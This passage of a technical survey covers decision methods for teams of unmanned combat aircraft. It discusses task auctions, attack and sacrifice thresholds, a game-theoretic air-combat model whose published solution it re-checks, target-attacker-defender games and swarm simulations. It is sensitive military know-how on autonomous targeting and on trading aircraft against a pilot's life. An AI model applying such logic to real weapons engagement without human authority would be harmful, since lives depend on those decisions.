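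The auction also takes time. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) puts the maximum number of rounds at the number of assignments multiplied by the number of radio links a message must cross to reach the farthest member. Four assignments and two links give a maximum of eight rounds, or 0.8 seconds if each round takes 100 milliseconds. But the proof assumes that the network stays connected, its links don't change and all members exchange bids at the same time. Choi and colleagues showed that their algorithm copes with changes in the network, but if the network splits, each group may hold its own auction and send an aircraft after H1.

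Both guarantees also depend on diminishing marginal gain, which means that the score an aircraft gives to a task must never rise because it has taken on other tasks. In the example, H3 was worth 6 to U2 on its own and 5 after H1, so the condition holds. The condition fails when one task makes another easier. If jamming a radar improves the chances of a later attack, the attack is worth more to an aircraft that has already won the jamming task. If that aircraft then loses the jamming task, it must withdraw its high bid for the attack, which reopens the bidding for both. In the worst case, the aircraft win and give up the same tasks indefinitely.

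*Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses the bundle algorithm to divide observations among satellites, although its scores do not strictly meet the condition. It adjusts the bids so that the auction still settles, but some bids then no longer match the true scores. The algorithm can also produce worse results when extra tasks lower the total score. In simulations of such a case, *Sample Greedy Based Task Allocation for Multiple Robot Systems* (2019) found that the bundle algorithm scored about 50% as much as the paper's own method with 200 tasks, and about 40% with 300.

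### When one target needs several weapons

The bundle algorithm gives each task to a single aircraft, but the best plan in the first example sent two missiles at H1. Accepting two bids for H1 does not work, because the bids cannot be added together. U2 and U3 would each bid 5 points for H1, but together they remove 7.5 points rather than 10.

In *Distributed Marginal Return*, Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) allow only one change to the plan per target in each round. Each aircraft calculates how much each possible use of its own weapons would improve the current plan, and shares the results with the others as bids. The team accepts the largest bid, deletes every other bid that involves the same weapon or target, and repeats this with the remaining bids. Mammadov and colleagues proved that the gains from the accepted bids add up, because no two of them affect the same target.

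In the first round of the first example, U2, U3 and U4 each bid 5 for H1 and 3 for H2. U2 gets H1 and U3 gets H2. In the second round, U4 would now remove 2.5 points at H1 or 1.5 at H2, so it joins U2 against H1. No further change would help, and the team has found the best assignment in two rounds.

The method stops when no change to a single weapon improves the plan, even if a better plan exists. In the case where U2 and U3 have each other's targets, moving either of them alone makes the plan worse. Only swapping their targets would improve it, but the method does not test swaps, so it would leave the plan unchanged.

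Lost messages are a more serious problem for aircraft in combat. Each aircraft has to wait for bids from all the others before it updates the plan, so one silent aircraft can hold up the whole team. The design also assumes that no aircraft knows how many others there are, so it is unclear how an aircraft would know it had heard from everyone. In simulations the method did significantly better than two earlier ones, but one of those was at a disadvantage because it allows only one weapon per target.

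### Deciding not to attack

The formula at the start of this section counts only what happens to the enemy, so firing another missile always looks worthwhile. Norkin, like Mammadov and colleagues, makes holding fire possible by adding the cost of the weapons to the total. An attack then has to remove more enemy value than the weapons cost.

An unmanned combat aircraft may come back, so its cost in an attack is its value multiplied by the chance of losing it. Leaving aside the price of the missile, one aircraft should attack one target only if

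p × V > r × C.

Here p is the chance of destroying the target, V is the target's value, r is the chance of losing the aircraft and C is the value its owner puts on it. If p is 0.5, V is 6 and r is 0.3, the attack is worthwhile when C is below 10.

The same reasoning applies to the whole team. Suppose each of the three aircraft in the first example has a 0.25 chance of being lost if it attacks. The possible gains are still 5 points for the first missile at H1, 3 for the first at H2 and 2.5 for the second at H1. The table shows how the best plan depends on the value of the aircraft.

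| Value put on each aircraft | Expected loss per attack | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Below 2.5 | Two attack H1, one attacks H2 |
| 10 to 12 | 2.5 to 3 | One attacks each target |
| 12 to 20 | 3 to 5 | One attacks H1 |
| Above 20 | Above 5 | None attacks |

The sensors, weapons and enemy are the same in every row, so changing only the value placed on the team's own aircraft can make the team bolder or more cautious. No calculation can find the right value. The purchase price is a starting point, and it explains why a team of attritable aircraft might attack where a manned formation would turn back. But an aircraft's value also depends on what the team still needs it for. The coordinator is worth more than its price, and so is every aircraft in a team that needs all its remaining members to elect a leader. The manned aircraft that the team protects is harder to value, and its value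 matters mainly for decisions about sacrifice. Whatever values the software uses, its plan remains a proposal until a human with engagement authority approves it.

This threshold compares attacking now with not attacking. It does not help the team choose between holding position and withdrawing, because that choice depends on what is likely to happen next. Waiting can be valuable because the team learns something, such as whether its last shot hit. Norkin notes that firing shots one at a time and stopping after a hit gives the same chance of success as firing them together, but uses fewer weapons on average. If two missiles each have a 0.5 chance of hitting, the second is needed only half the time, so the team fires 1.5 on average instead of 2. In air combat, however, the enemy may fire back between shots.

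Assigning a fixed expected loss to each attack also ignores the protection that aircraft give each other. Suppose H2 is worth 6, each aircraft is worth 12, and a lone attacker has a 0.3 chance of being lost. It would gain 3 points and lose 3.6 on average, so it should not attack. If two aircraft attack together, the enemy has to divide its attention, and the risk to each might fall to 0.1. Together they would gain 4.5 points and lose 2.4 on average, so the joint attack is worthwhile. But in an auction where each aircraft bids based only on what it would gain by attacking alone, neither would bid first. This is another case where gains do not diminish, and it is common because mutual protection is a main reason for flying in formation.

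### When the enemy also chooses

H1 and H2 have so far been passive targets, but real opponents choose whom to attack too. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. *Game Theory in defence applications* (Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues, 2021) reviews its military uses and defines the basic terms. A pure strategy is a complete plan of action. A mixed strategy chooses at random among several pure strategies, with a set probability for each. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone.

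Rock-paper-scissors shows why a player might choose at random. Anyone who always plays rock will lose to paper, and in the only equilibrium, both players pick each option at random a third of the time. The game is zero-sum, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In some other zero-sum games, each side has a single best plan and gains nothing by hiding it.

Özpala, Efe and Sever (2017), in *Multiple UAV Engagement Decision by Game Theory*, modelled a fight between two teams of identical unmanned combat aircraft, Blue and Red, as a zero-sum game. A team's strategy assigns each of its aircraft an opponent to engage. Their method first gives every pair of opponents a superiority score between −1 and +1, with positive scores favouring Blue. The score is a weighted sum of three parts: which aircraft is better placed behind the other, how well the distance suits the weapons, and how their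 speeds compare.

In the example, four Blue aircraft fight four Red ones. B4 has the advantage over three of the Red aircraft and is level with the other. B1 and B2 have the advantage only over R4.

Each of the four Blue aircraft can engage any of four opponents, so Blue has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 strategies. Red also has 256, which makes 65,536 possible fights. For each fight, the method estimates how long every aircraft would survive. Aircraft at a larger disadvantage are defeated earlier. The method then removes aircraft one by one, starting with the earliest defeat, and a removed aircraft cannot defeat others. The payoff is the number of Blue aircraft left minus the number of Red aircraft left, divided by four. A payoff of 0.25 means that Blue finishes with one more aircraft than Red.

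Özpala and colleagues reported that this game had no equilibrium in pure strategies. Finding a mixed equilibrium in such a large table is slow, so they made the table smaller. They removed dominated strategies, which are always worse than some other strategy. They also added up each strategy's payoffs and kept at most the 20 strategies with the best totals on each side. This left 11 strategies for Blue and 10 for Red.

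The published solution for the smaller game is mixed. Blue should play strategies 185, 243, 195 and 51 with probabilities of 0.333, 0.297, 0.203 and 0.167. Red should play strategy 98 half the time, strategy 26 a third of the time, and strategies 46 and 42 with probabilities of 0.105 and 0.062. In strategy 185, B1 and B3 both engage R3, although R3 has the advantage over each of them, while B2 and B4 engage opponents they can beat. The method is meant to find this sort of teamwork, since an aircraft acting only for itself would not choose to engage R3.

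### Checking the published solution

The paper lists all 110 payoffs of the reduced game, so readers can check the solution. If Blue always plays strategy 185, its payoff is 0.25 against six of Red's strategies and 0 against the other four, so Blue can guarantee itself at least 0. If Red always plays strategy 34, Blue's payoff is 0 or less whatever Blue does. Neither side can improve on these choices, so the reduced game has a pure solution with a payoff of 0, and neither team needs to choose at random.

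The published mixtures do worse than these pure strategies.

| Choice | Worst result for the side that makes it |
|---|---|
| Blue always plays 185 | Payoff of 0 |
| Blue plays the published mixture | Payoff of about −0.04 |
| Red always plays 34 | Payoff of 0 |
| Red plays the published mixture | Payoff of about 0.23 to Blue |

The difference is small for Blue but large for Red. When both sides use their published mixtures, Blue's payoff is only about 0.01. If Blue switches to strategy 185 while Red keeps its mixture, Blue finishes with nearly one aircraft more than Red on average. Blue therefore has a clear reason to switch, so the mixtures are not an equilibrium of the printed game.

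The full game may not have a pure solution. Removing dominated strategies cannot create a pure solution in a zero-sum game that had none. If Özpala and colleagues were right that the full game has none, the second step of their reduction must have removed a strategy that affected the solution, unless the printed table contains an error. That step is risky because it removes strategies based on their totals, so it could discard a Red strategy that does badly against most Blue strategies but is the best reply to 185. A strategy's total can also be a poor guide to its guarantee. Of the four strategies in Blue's mixture, 185 has the lowest listed "winning percentage", at 28.5, but it has the best guarantee in the printed table.

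The reduction should also have removed strategies 194 and 242, which do worse than 185 against all ten Red strategies. Leaving them in does not change the solution, but it is another reason to doubt the calculation. The paper does not give the weights in the superiority scores, the speeds of the aircraft or the constants used to estimate survival times, so nobody else can rebuild the full table to check it.

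Even a correct solution would be weak evidence that the method works in combat, because Özpala and colleagues tried it on one starting position and did not compare it with a simpler rule. They describe one such rule for manned formations, in which the leader takes on the opposing leader and the others share the remaining opponents.

The number of possible fights the method has to cover also grows quickly as aircraft are added. Five against five gives 3,125 strategies a side and nearly ten million possible fights, and six against six gives more than two billion. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) consider game-theory methods too slow for real combat with many aircraft, and used expert rules instead in *Tactical Coordination-Based Decision Making for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles Maneuvering*. Other researchers train software in simulated fights.

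### What the game takes for granted

Özpala and colleagues assume that every aircraft knows the situation of all the others, friendly and hostile, in nearly real time, and that the only thing each side doesn't know is the other's plan. They call this a game of incomplete information, but in game theory that term usually means that players are unsure of something like the opponent's strength or aims. Here both teams could work out the same table of payoffs.

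In combat, Blue may not have detected every Red aircraft. If a fifth one is out of sight, Blue's table has the wrong number of opponents, and its strategy no longer guarantees a payoff of 0. Smaller errors also matter when a score is close to zero, because a slight change in position can turn an advantage into a disadvantage. Complete information is still a common assumption. Liu and colleagues, who simulated two unmanned aircraft against one opponent, also gave both sides each other's positions and speeds because sensing was not their subject. Auctions depend on good information as well. They can stop two aircraft from choosing the same target, but they cannot correct a mistake about where it is.

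Özpala and colleagues also claim that unmanned teams have an advantage because their aircraft can act solely for the team, whereas pilots put staying alive first and generally put their own advantage above the team's. They cite no evidence for the claim about pilots, and their own account of manned formations, in which a leader assigns opponents to everyone, describes a team decision. Pilots do have a reason to protect themselves that machines lack, but training and orders exist partly to overcome it. Liu and colleagues make a more modest claim, also without measuring it, that roles in manned formations are more fixed because of the limits of pilots and equipment.

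The second part is true only if the designers make it so. Software that scored each aircraft on its own survival would make it act as selfishly as the pilots in the paper. "The team's advantage" also needs a definition, and the paper's is debatable. Its payoff counts only the difference between the two sides' surviving aircraft, so finishing with four against three scores the same as finishing with one against none. A commander who has to fight again the next day would strongly prefer the first.

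The game has no option to withdraw either. If both teams withdrew before the fight, each would keep four aircraft and the payoff would be 0, the same as the payoff of the pure solution in the printed game. By the paper's measure, Blue should therefore be indifferent between withdrawing and fighting to equal losses. If Blue values its own aircraft even slightly more than Red's, it should withdraw unless it has something to protect.

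## How a team can decide to sacrifice an aircraft

To protect the manned fighter it escorts, a team may need to stay in a fight it would otherwise leave and accept losses that no commander would ask of a crew. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, said that mixed formations allow "a whole range of tactics that we currently would not contemplate", according to Flying's *Air Force Looking To Manned, Unmanned Aircraft Teaming*.

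*Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones* (2017) uses the term "altruistic decision" for sacrificing a few members of a swarm so that the rest can complete their mission. When the purpose is to protect a manned fighter, the team must also consider a person's life, and people disagree about how to count it.

### Forms of sacrifice

An unmanned aircraft can go first into a dangerous area, as whole swarms do in scenarios that Fortune (2024) described. A commander can decide to send it first well before any missile is in the air, when nobody knows which aircraft, if any, the enemy will hit.

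An unmanned aircraft can also draw fire as a decoy, as expendable aircraft have done in past wars. *Clarity and Consequence*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, points out that a decoy that attracts a missile also lets the pilot carry on with the task, because a pilot under missile attack has to break off and manoeuvre defensively. The decoy may survive if the missile misses, but it protects nobody if the enemy ignores it.

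A team makes a less obvious sacrifice when an unmanned aircraft uses its last weapon to defend the fighter. The unmanned aircraft may fly home undamaged, but it can no longer attack or stop the next threat, so the team has one fewer armed aircraft for the rest of the fight.

In the most extreme form of sacrifice, an unmanned aircraft places itself between a missile and the manned fighter. In 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unmanned Flying Teammates* predicted that future unmanned aircraft would make "kamikaze attacks to defend their wingmen". The aircraft will probably not survive, and the team has only seconds to choose which one to send. A person may not have time to compare the candidates, so someone has to give the software a rule for choosing beforehand. Law and policy determine whether a human must still approve the software's choice.

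### Comparing expected losses

The simplest rule resembles the one for deciding whether to attack. The team compares the expected loss it prevents with the expected loss it causes. The sacrifice is worthwhile if

(a − b) × F > s × C.

Here a is the chance of losing the fighter without protection, b is the chance of losing it with protection, and F is the combined value of the fighter and its pilot. The variable s is the chance of losing the unmanned aircraft if it protects the fighter, and C is that aircraft's value.

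In an invented example, protection cuts the fighter's chance of loss from 0.4 to 0.1, and the unmanned aircraft protecting it has a 0.8 chance of being lost. If the fighter is worth F and the unmanned aircraft is worth C, the sacrifice is worthwhile when 0.3 × F is more than 0.8 × C, so F must be more than about 2.67 times C. If the fighter is worth four times as much as the unmanned aircraft, the team prevents an expected loss equal to 1.2 unmanned aircraft and expects to lose 0.8 of one, so it should go ahead. If the fighter is worth only twice as much, the prevented loss falls to 0.6 and the team should not go ahead.

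Officials put the price of a CCA at about a third of a manned fighter's, which gives a ratio of about 3. At that ratio, the sacrifice is only just worthwhile on purchase price alone, without counting the pilot.

The calculation also assumes that the unmanned aircraft would be safe if it did not help. If it already had a 0.3 chance of being lost, protecting the fighter would add only 0.5 to its risk, and the required ratio would fall from 2.67 to 1.67. Errors in the estimates matter just as much. If protection cuts the fighter's risk to 0.2 instead of 0.1, the required ratio rises from 2.67 to 4.

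*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) applies a similar test to proposed actions in general. Its software for small drones may act on its own only when the action's expected value is greater than the loss to the mission. A human operator decides on some of the plans that raise concerns.

### Saving an aircraft for a later threat

The rule so far treats the fight as if it ended with this missile. In fact the fighter still has to get home, and it will do so with one fewer aircraft to protect it. Let d be the amount by which losing the unmanned aircraft raises the fighter's risk later in the flight. The sacrifice is then worthwhile if

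(a − b) × F > s × C + s × d × F.

The new term grows with the value of the fighter, so raising that value is no longer enough to decide whether to sacrifice an aircraft. The table uses the same invented numbers as before.

| Rise in the fighter's later risk if the unmanned aircraft is lost | How many times more than the unmanned aircraft the fighter must be worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 |
| 0.1 | 3.64 |
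| 0.2 | 5.71 |
| 0.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.375 or more | No value is high enough |

The limit of 0.375 takes into account only the risk to the pilot. At that limit, protection lowers the pilot's present risk by 0.3 but has a 0.8 chance of raising the later risk by 0.375, which is an expected increase of 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3. The pilot therefore gains nothing, and the team probably loses an aircraft.

This is a simplification, because it assumes that the fighter survives the present threat and goes on to meet the later risk. The exact limit depends on how large that later risk would be with the unmanned aircraft beside the fighter. If the fighter's chance of surviving the present threat doesn't depend on whether the unmanned aircraft survives, the limit is about 0.42 for a later risk of zero, 0.375 for a risk of 0.1, and about 0.33 for a risk of 0.2.

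Even a commander who gives the pilot absolute priority should not always sacrifice an aircraft at the first threat. Suppose one unmanned aircraft remains with the fighter and is certain to be lost if the team uses it to protect the fighter. Using it now would cut the fighter's risk from 0.2 to 0.1, but a more dangerous threat will follow, and using it then would cut the risk from 0.6 to 0.1. The pilot's chance of surviving both threats is 36% (0.9 × 0.4) if the team uses the aircraft now and 72% (0.8 × 0.9) if the team saves it for the second threat. These figures do not depend on the unmanned aircraft's own value.

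The second threat may never come. With these numbers, the team should save the aircraft if the chance of a second threat is above about 22%. In combat, any estimate of that chance is little better than a guess. The software will hold aircraft back while the enemy shoots down the fighter if its estimate is too high, and sacrifice them too early if it is too low.

The later risk also helps in choosing between U1 and U3 in the opening example, where U1 is the coordinator and U3 is farther from the fighter. Suppose sending U1 would cut the fighter's risk from the missile from 0.4 to 0.1, and sending U3 would cut it to 0.2. Either aircraft would have a 0.8 chance of being lost. Losing U1 would raise the later risk by 0.2, because the survivors would have to replace their coordinator during the fight, while losing U3 would raise it by 0.05. Sending U1 therefore lowers the fighter's total risk by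 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.14, and sending U3 lowers it by 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16. U3 is the better choice for the pilot, although it gives less protection against the missile.

### Should the pilot's life have a price?

All these cost comparisons need a value for F, which includes the value of the pilot's life. Governments already put a figure on saving a life when they decide which road improvements to pay for. Using the same figure for every decision makes the decisions consistent, and people can argue about the figure before the flight.

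One objection is that no sum of money can stand for a pilot's life. A more practical one is that the pilot's protection depends on the price of the unmanned aircraft. Suppose an air force values a fighter and its pilot at 100 and an unmanned aircraft at 33. The ratio is just over 3, so the unmanned aircraft should protect the fighter. If higher production costs then raise the unmanned aircraft's value to 40, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the same software leaves the fighter unprotected, which few pilots would accept.

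The alternative is a strict ranking, in which the software chooses the plan with the lowest risk to crews and considers the loss of unmanned aircraft only to break a tie. Mathematicians call this ranking lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Nobody has to assign a value to the pilot's life, and crews can easily understand the rule.

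But exact ties almost never occur, so the loss of unmanned aircraft would hardly ever affect the choice. Suppose one plan loses all five unmanned aircraft and leaves the pilot with a 0.100 chance of being lost, while another loses none and leaves a chance of 0.101. A strict ranking selects the first plan. No air force can estimate such risks to three decimal places, so an error in the estimate could decide whether five aircraft are sacrificed.

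The ranking can also defeat its own purpose, because aircraft sacrificed today cannot protect later crews. Even someone who cares only about crews therefore has a reason to value the aircraft. If each of five aircraft would have lowered the risk to later crews by a total of 0.01, sacrificing all five to lower one pilot's risk by 0.001 increases the number of pilots the air force can expect to lose.

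A natural repair is to treat two risks as equal if they differ by less than, say, 0.02, and then choose the plan that loses fewer aircraft. This rule can make the software's preferences circular, as these three plans show.

| Plan | Risk to the pilot | Unmanned aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 3 |
| B | 0.115 | 2 |
| C | 0.130 | 1 |

B is better than A because their risks count as equal and B loses fewer aircraft. C is better than B for the same reason. But A is better than C because their risks differ by 0.03, which is too much to count as equal, and the pilot's safety comes first. So whichever plan the software selects, another is better by the same rules.

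Setting a limit avoids the circle. The commander might require the pilot's risk to be at most 0.12, and the software would then choose the plan that meets this limit and loses the fewest aircraft, which is B. Norkin's minimum chance of hitting an important target works in a similar way. One drawback is that somebody has to choose the limit, and there may be no plan that meets it. Another is that once a plan meets the limit, reducing the pilot's risk further doesn't count in its favor.

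In practice, placing a high value on the pilot leads to much the same decisions as a strict ranking. If the fighter and its pilot are worth 50 times as much as an unmanned aircraft, an aircraft with a 0.8 chance of being lost should protect them whenever it lowers their total risk by more than 0.016. The two approaches differ mainly over smaller reductions, where the strict ranking is hardest to justify. Cost weighting with a high, fixed ratio therefore looks like the better rule, provided that it includes later threats and that the ratio doesn't change with the price of the aircraft. Someone must still choose the ratio and justify it.

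### The target-attacker-defender game

The expected-loss rule takes the benefit of protection as given, but whether an aircraft can protect the fighter at all depends on where the aircraft, the fighter and the attacker are and how fast each can move. Differential games, in which players move continuously and keep reacting to one another, deal with this kind of question. Rufus Isaacs developed the theory at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, as Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020) recount in *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games*. In an early problem about defending a third party, a ship launches a weapon to stop an incoming torpedo.

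The version for aircraft has three players. A missile, the Attacker, chases an aircraft, the Target, and a Defender tries to reach the Attacker before it reaches the Target. In *Escape Regions of the Active Target Defense Differential Game* (Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter, 2015), the Defender is also a missile, which might come from the Target's wingman. The players move on a flat plane at constant speeds and can change direction instantly. The Attacker is faster than the Target, and the Defender is as fast as the Attacker.

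The Target and the Defender play as a team against the Attacker. If the Defender can stop the Attacker in time, the payoff is the distance between the Target and the Attacker at the moment of interception. The defending team tries to maximize this distance, while the Attacker tries to minimize it, perhaps to do some damage without reaching the Target. The game is zero-sum, like the air battle in the previous section, but here each side has a single best course of action.

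The payoff does not include the loss of the Defender. The game can therefore show how to protect the Target and whether protection is certain to work, but not whether saving the Target is worth losing the Defender. To decide that, the team still needs the expected-loss rule or a strict ranking.

#### Who wins from where

The Attacker and Defender missiles are equally fast, so the perpendicular bisector of the line between them separates the points each can reach first. A Target that starts on the Defender's side of the bisector can therefore escape, while one that starts on the Attacker's side has to reach the bisector before the Attacker catches it.

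In the simplest case, the Target is on a straight path between the two missiles, the Attacker and the Defender. The missiles are 12 units apart, so the line is 6 units from each. The Target starts 3 units from the Attacker and flies towards the Defender at half the missiles' speed. It reaches the line after flying 3 units, at the same moment as both missiles, which have each flown 6. This starting position is the border between escape and capture. If the Target starts any closer to the Attacker, the Attacker catches it before it reaches the line.

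For other positions, the calculation uses the points that the Target and the Attacker would reach at the same time. These points form a circle around the Target, called an Apollonius circle, and the Target can reach any point inside it before the Attacker. The Target can escape if part of the circle lies across the line, because the Defender can cover points there that the Target can reach before the Attacker.

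Weintraub and colleagues give the equation for the border. Written in terms of distances, it means that the Target can escape if

(DT − AT) ÷ AD < the Target's speed ÷ the Attacker's speed.

DT is the distance from the Defender to the Target, AT is the distance from the Attacker to the Target, and AD is the distance between the two missiles. In an example from Garcia and colleagues, the missiles are again 12 units apart. The Target is 3 units from the line on the Attacker's side and 2 units off the straight path between the missiles. The left side of the formula is 0.468, so the Target needs at least 46.8% of the Attacker's speed. It has 50% and escapes, but the Attacker is only 0.21 units from the Target when the Defender stops it.

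The formula can help a team exclude candidates before it compares expected losses. Suppose a missile is 3 units behind a fighter that flies at 50% of the missile's speed. U1 is 8 units straight ahead of the fighter and U3 is 12 units ahead, and each could launch a Defender. With U1, the fighter needs (8 − 3) ÷ 11, or 45%, of the missile's speed, so it can escape. With U3, it needs (12 − 3) ÷ 15, or 60%, so it can't be sure of escaping. If U3 were the only candidate, sending it would help only if the missile took a poor course.

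A faster Defender protects the Target from more positions. Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter (2015) worked out this case in *Active Target Defense Differential Game with a Fast Defender*. The only points the Attacker can now reach before the Defender are inside a circle, and the Target has to leave that circle instead of crossing a line. By their formula, making the Defender 25% faster than the Attacker in the last worked example would reduce the speed the Target needs from 46.8% to about 39% of the Attacker's.

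#### Why cooperation helps

In this model, the Attacker always catches the slower Target if there is no Defender. A Defender lets the Target escape from some positions, and from more if the Target takes the Defender into account when choosing its course.

Suppose the missiles are 12 units apart. The Target is 3.2 units from the line on the Attacker's side and 3 units off the straight path, and it flies at half the Attacker's speed. If it takes the instinctive course, directly away from the Attacker, the Attacker catches it 0.4 units short of the line, before the Defender can get there. If it turns more sharply towards the line, it crosses before the Attacker arrives, and the Defender stops the Attacker about a quarter of a unit away. The Defender is equally good in both cases, so the outcome depends on the Target's course.

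Garcia and colleagues describe earlier research that supports this point. It compared one-way cooperation, in which one partner adapts to the other's known plans, with two-way cooperation, in which both continuously exchange their positions and intentions. Two-way cooperation performed better, as one would expect, but the comparison assumed that the Attacker did not know about the Defender and always followed a known rule.

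In a real team, the fighter's pilot or autopilot would therefore have to help protect it by flying the calculated course. A pilot who doesn't trust the calculation may turn the other way. The two aircraft also need a working radio link when the enemy is most likely to be jamming it.

### What the 2020 paper completed and corrected

The early papers gave the best courses when the Target can escape, but nobody had proved which courses are best when it cannot. Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter (2020) did so in *The Complete Differential Game of Active Target Defense*. In their solution, the defending team tries to minimize the distance between the Defender and the Target at the time of capture, while the Attacker tries to maximize it. At the border between escape and capture, this solution agrees with the earlier one, and all three players meet at the same point at the same time.

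Closing the distance is useful because the Attacker may fly a poor course, which can let the players cross the border into positions from which the Target can escape. A defending team that had given up could not take advantage of that mistake.

The paper also corrected a 2019 solution by Liang and colleagues, who had assumed that the Attacker wants to catch the Target as quickly as possible and therefore flies straight at it the whole time. Garcia and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the Target flies at half the Attacker's speed and starts in a position from which the Attacker should win. The Attacker does win if it follows the best course, but if it flies straight at the Target, the defending team crosses the border almost at once and the Defender eventually stops the Attacker.

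The starting position in the counterexample is very close to the border. By the distance formula, the Target would need 50.3% of the Attacker's speed to escape, and it has 50%. The example proves that flying straight at the Target is not always safe for the Attacker, but it doesn't show how often the mistake would matter.

### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that all players know exactly where the others are, but near the border a small position error can reverse the result. In the example where the Target needs 46.8% of the Attacker's speed, suppose the Attacker is really one unit closer along the straight path than the sensors indicate. The Target then needs 58% and cannot be sure of escaping, although the software calculates that it can.

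Isaacs thought that games with limited information were the most important subject for future research. Weintraub and colleagues mention one study of the three-player game that adds models of the sensors and estimates positions from imperfect measurements. *Differential Game Strategies for Defending a Circular Target Under Perception Constraints* (2025) divides an attack on a fixed area into three stages. At first, nobody detects the attacker. In the second stage, the attacker is within the area's sensor range but can't yet see the defender. In the last stage, both sides can see each other. The defender can therefore move during the second stage without the attacker reacting, which isn't possible in the game with complete information.

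There is also only one Attacker. If there were several, a Defender used against one would not be available for the next. *Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments* (2025) studies a single defender that meets attackers one after another and has to consider how each encounter affects the later ones. A team deciding whether to save an unmanned aircraft for a later threat faces the same problem, although the defender in the paper survives each encounter and its position is what matters.

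*Distributed Attacker Assignment and Interception Control in Multi-Agent Target-Attacker-Defender Games* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers many attackers and a larger number of defenders, which form a ring around a fixed target. The defenders share the directions from which they detect attackers, then divide the ring into sectors so that each has a similar amount of work. Under certain conditions, including that the attackers come from sufficiently different directions, each defender faces at most one attacker, and the large game splits into separate one-against-one games. The method needs no central controller, but attackers that arrive close together may not meet its conditions, and it assumes a fixed target, whereas a fighter moves.

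Another omission is whether the Defender is a missile or the unmanned aircraft itself. An aircraft that launches a missile as the Defender gives up a weapon and may survive. If the aircraft itself has to stop the Attacker, it is probably slower than the attacking missile, and the results for equal speeds no longer apply. Garcia and colleagues note that a slower Defender always fails in their model because the Attacker can fly around it, but that result depends on the Defender having to touch the Attacker exactly. Fan and colleagues let their defenders stop anything within a set distance, and in their simulations slower defenders intercepted faster attackers because they were already in position. An unmanned aircraft may therefore need to be near the right place before the enemy fires if it is to block a missile aimed at the fighter.

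The three-player game does not cover decoys, because its Attacker always knows which aircraft is the Target, and a decoy works only if the enemy mistakes it for the real target. Weintraub and colleagues mention a different game, in which a real evader and a false one work together against a single pursuer to help the real one escape. In both games the players follow exact mathematical rules of motion, whereas real aircraft have to turn, run short of fuel and sometimes miss.

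## Computer simulations of unmanned teams

The theories in the earlier sections each cover a single decision and leave out much of what happens in flight. A computer simulation can put a whole team into one fight, let aircraft run out of ammunition or fly out of radio range, and repeat the fight hundreds of times from different starting positions. Researchers can then measure the average result and how much the results vary. Most published models are still far simpler than real air combat.

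### Losing the leader

In *Voting-Based Scheme for Leader Election in Lead-Follow UAV Swarm with Constrained Communication*, Zuo, Yao and colleagues (2022) simulated a swarm of one leader and 30 to 100 followers, spread evenly over an area, and disabled the leader at the 50th step of each run. The followers waited ten steps for its heartbeat signal to return and then had 50 steps to elect a successor. The simulation did not include an enemy or model delays, and two aircraft could exchange messages perfectly within a set range and not at all beyond it.

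The scheme is based on Raft's elections, but Zuo and colleagues dropped the numbered terms and let members change their votes. Each follower scores itself by how close it is to the centre of the swarm and votes for the highest scorer it hears from. Aircraft near the centre also have the most neighbours, so high scorers can usually collect many votes.

With a radio range of 400 units and a threshold of half the swarm, about 70% of these elections finished in time, compared with fewer than 10% under a version of Raft. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the 70% could be off by about nine percentage points either way by chance, which is far too little to explain the gap. The gap closes when the radio range is longer, so five aircraft that stay within range of one another would probably gain little from the new scheme.

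The scheme also removes Raft's protection against having two leaders. Suppose U3 votes for U2, then hears from the better-placed U4 and votes for it too. If U2 has already counted the first vote, both candidates may reach the threshold, just as they could when a faulty aircraft voted twice. In some tests the threshold was only 15 votes in a swarm of 100, so six candidates could have reached it without anyone voting twice. Zuo and colleagues measured how often a leader emerged, how well it ranked and how long the election took, but not how often the swarm had more than one leader.

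The leader in *SwarmRaft* instead identifies drones with false satellite positions. Every drone sends the leader its position and its measured distances to the others. For each pair, the leader checks whether the measured distance fits the two reported positions. A match counts as a vote for the drone and a mismatch as a vote against it. If a drone's total is negative, the leader recalculates its position from its distances to the remaining trusted drones.

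If an enemy feeds false positions to U4 and U5 in a team of five, U2's distances to U1 and U3 match but those to U4 and U5 don't, so its total is zero and the leader keeps trusting it. U4 has at least three mismatches, so its total is −2 or lower. The margin is small, because one bad distance measurement would also give U2 a total of −2, even though its position is correct.

The simulated swarms had 3 to 17 drones, with as many false positions as the method can tolerate. Across 10,000 trials, the average error after correction fell from about 19 metres to 0.28 metres as the swarms grew. The correction is therefore least accurate in small teams, where losing track of a member matters most. The simulation assumes that every drone can communicate with every other, that all messages arrive in time and that the swarm already has a working leader. It never removes that leader, so it provides no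 evidence about replacing one.

In *RALLY* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), drones can change roles during flight. Eight to eleven simulated quadcopters must gather over target areas in groups of at least three while a pursuer chases them. On each drone, a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, takes a written description of the situation as input and proposes a destination. A smaller neural network then picks the drone's role. A commander goes where its own score would be highest, a coordinator weighs its own gain against the commander's, and an executor follows the coordinator. Drones within three metres of each other exchange proposals before the language model chooses the final destination.

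The network learned to pick roles by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives points (the reward) for the results and gradually favours the actions that earn more. Over 30 test runs, *RALLY* had the highest average reward and the smallest spread of four methods. The other three were a trained method without roles and two methods based on language models. Several drones could be commander at once. In one run the swarm split into groups of three and five, each with its own commander, much like the groups in Garcia-Molina's invitation algorithm.

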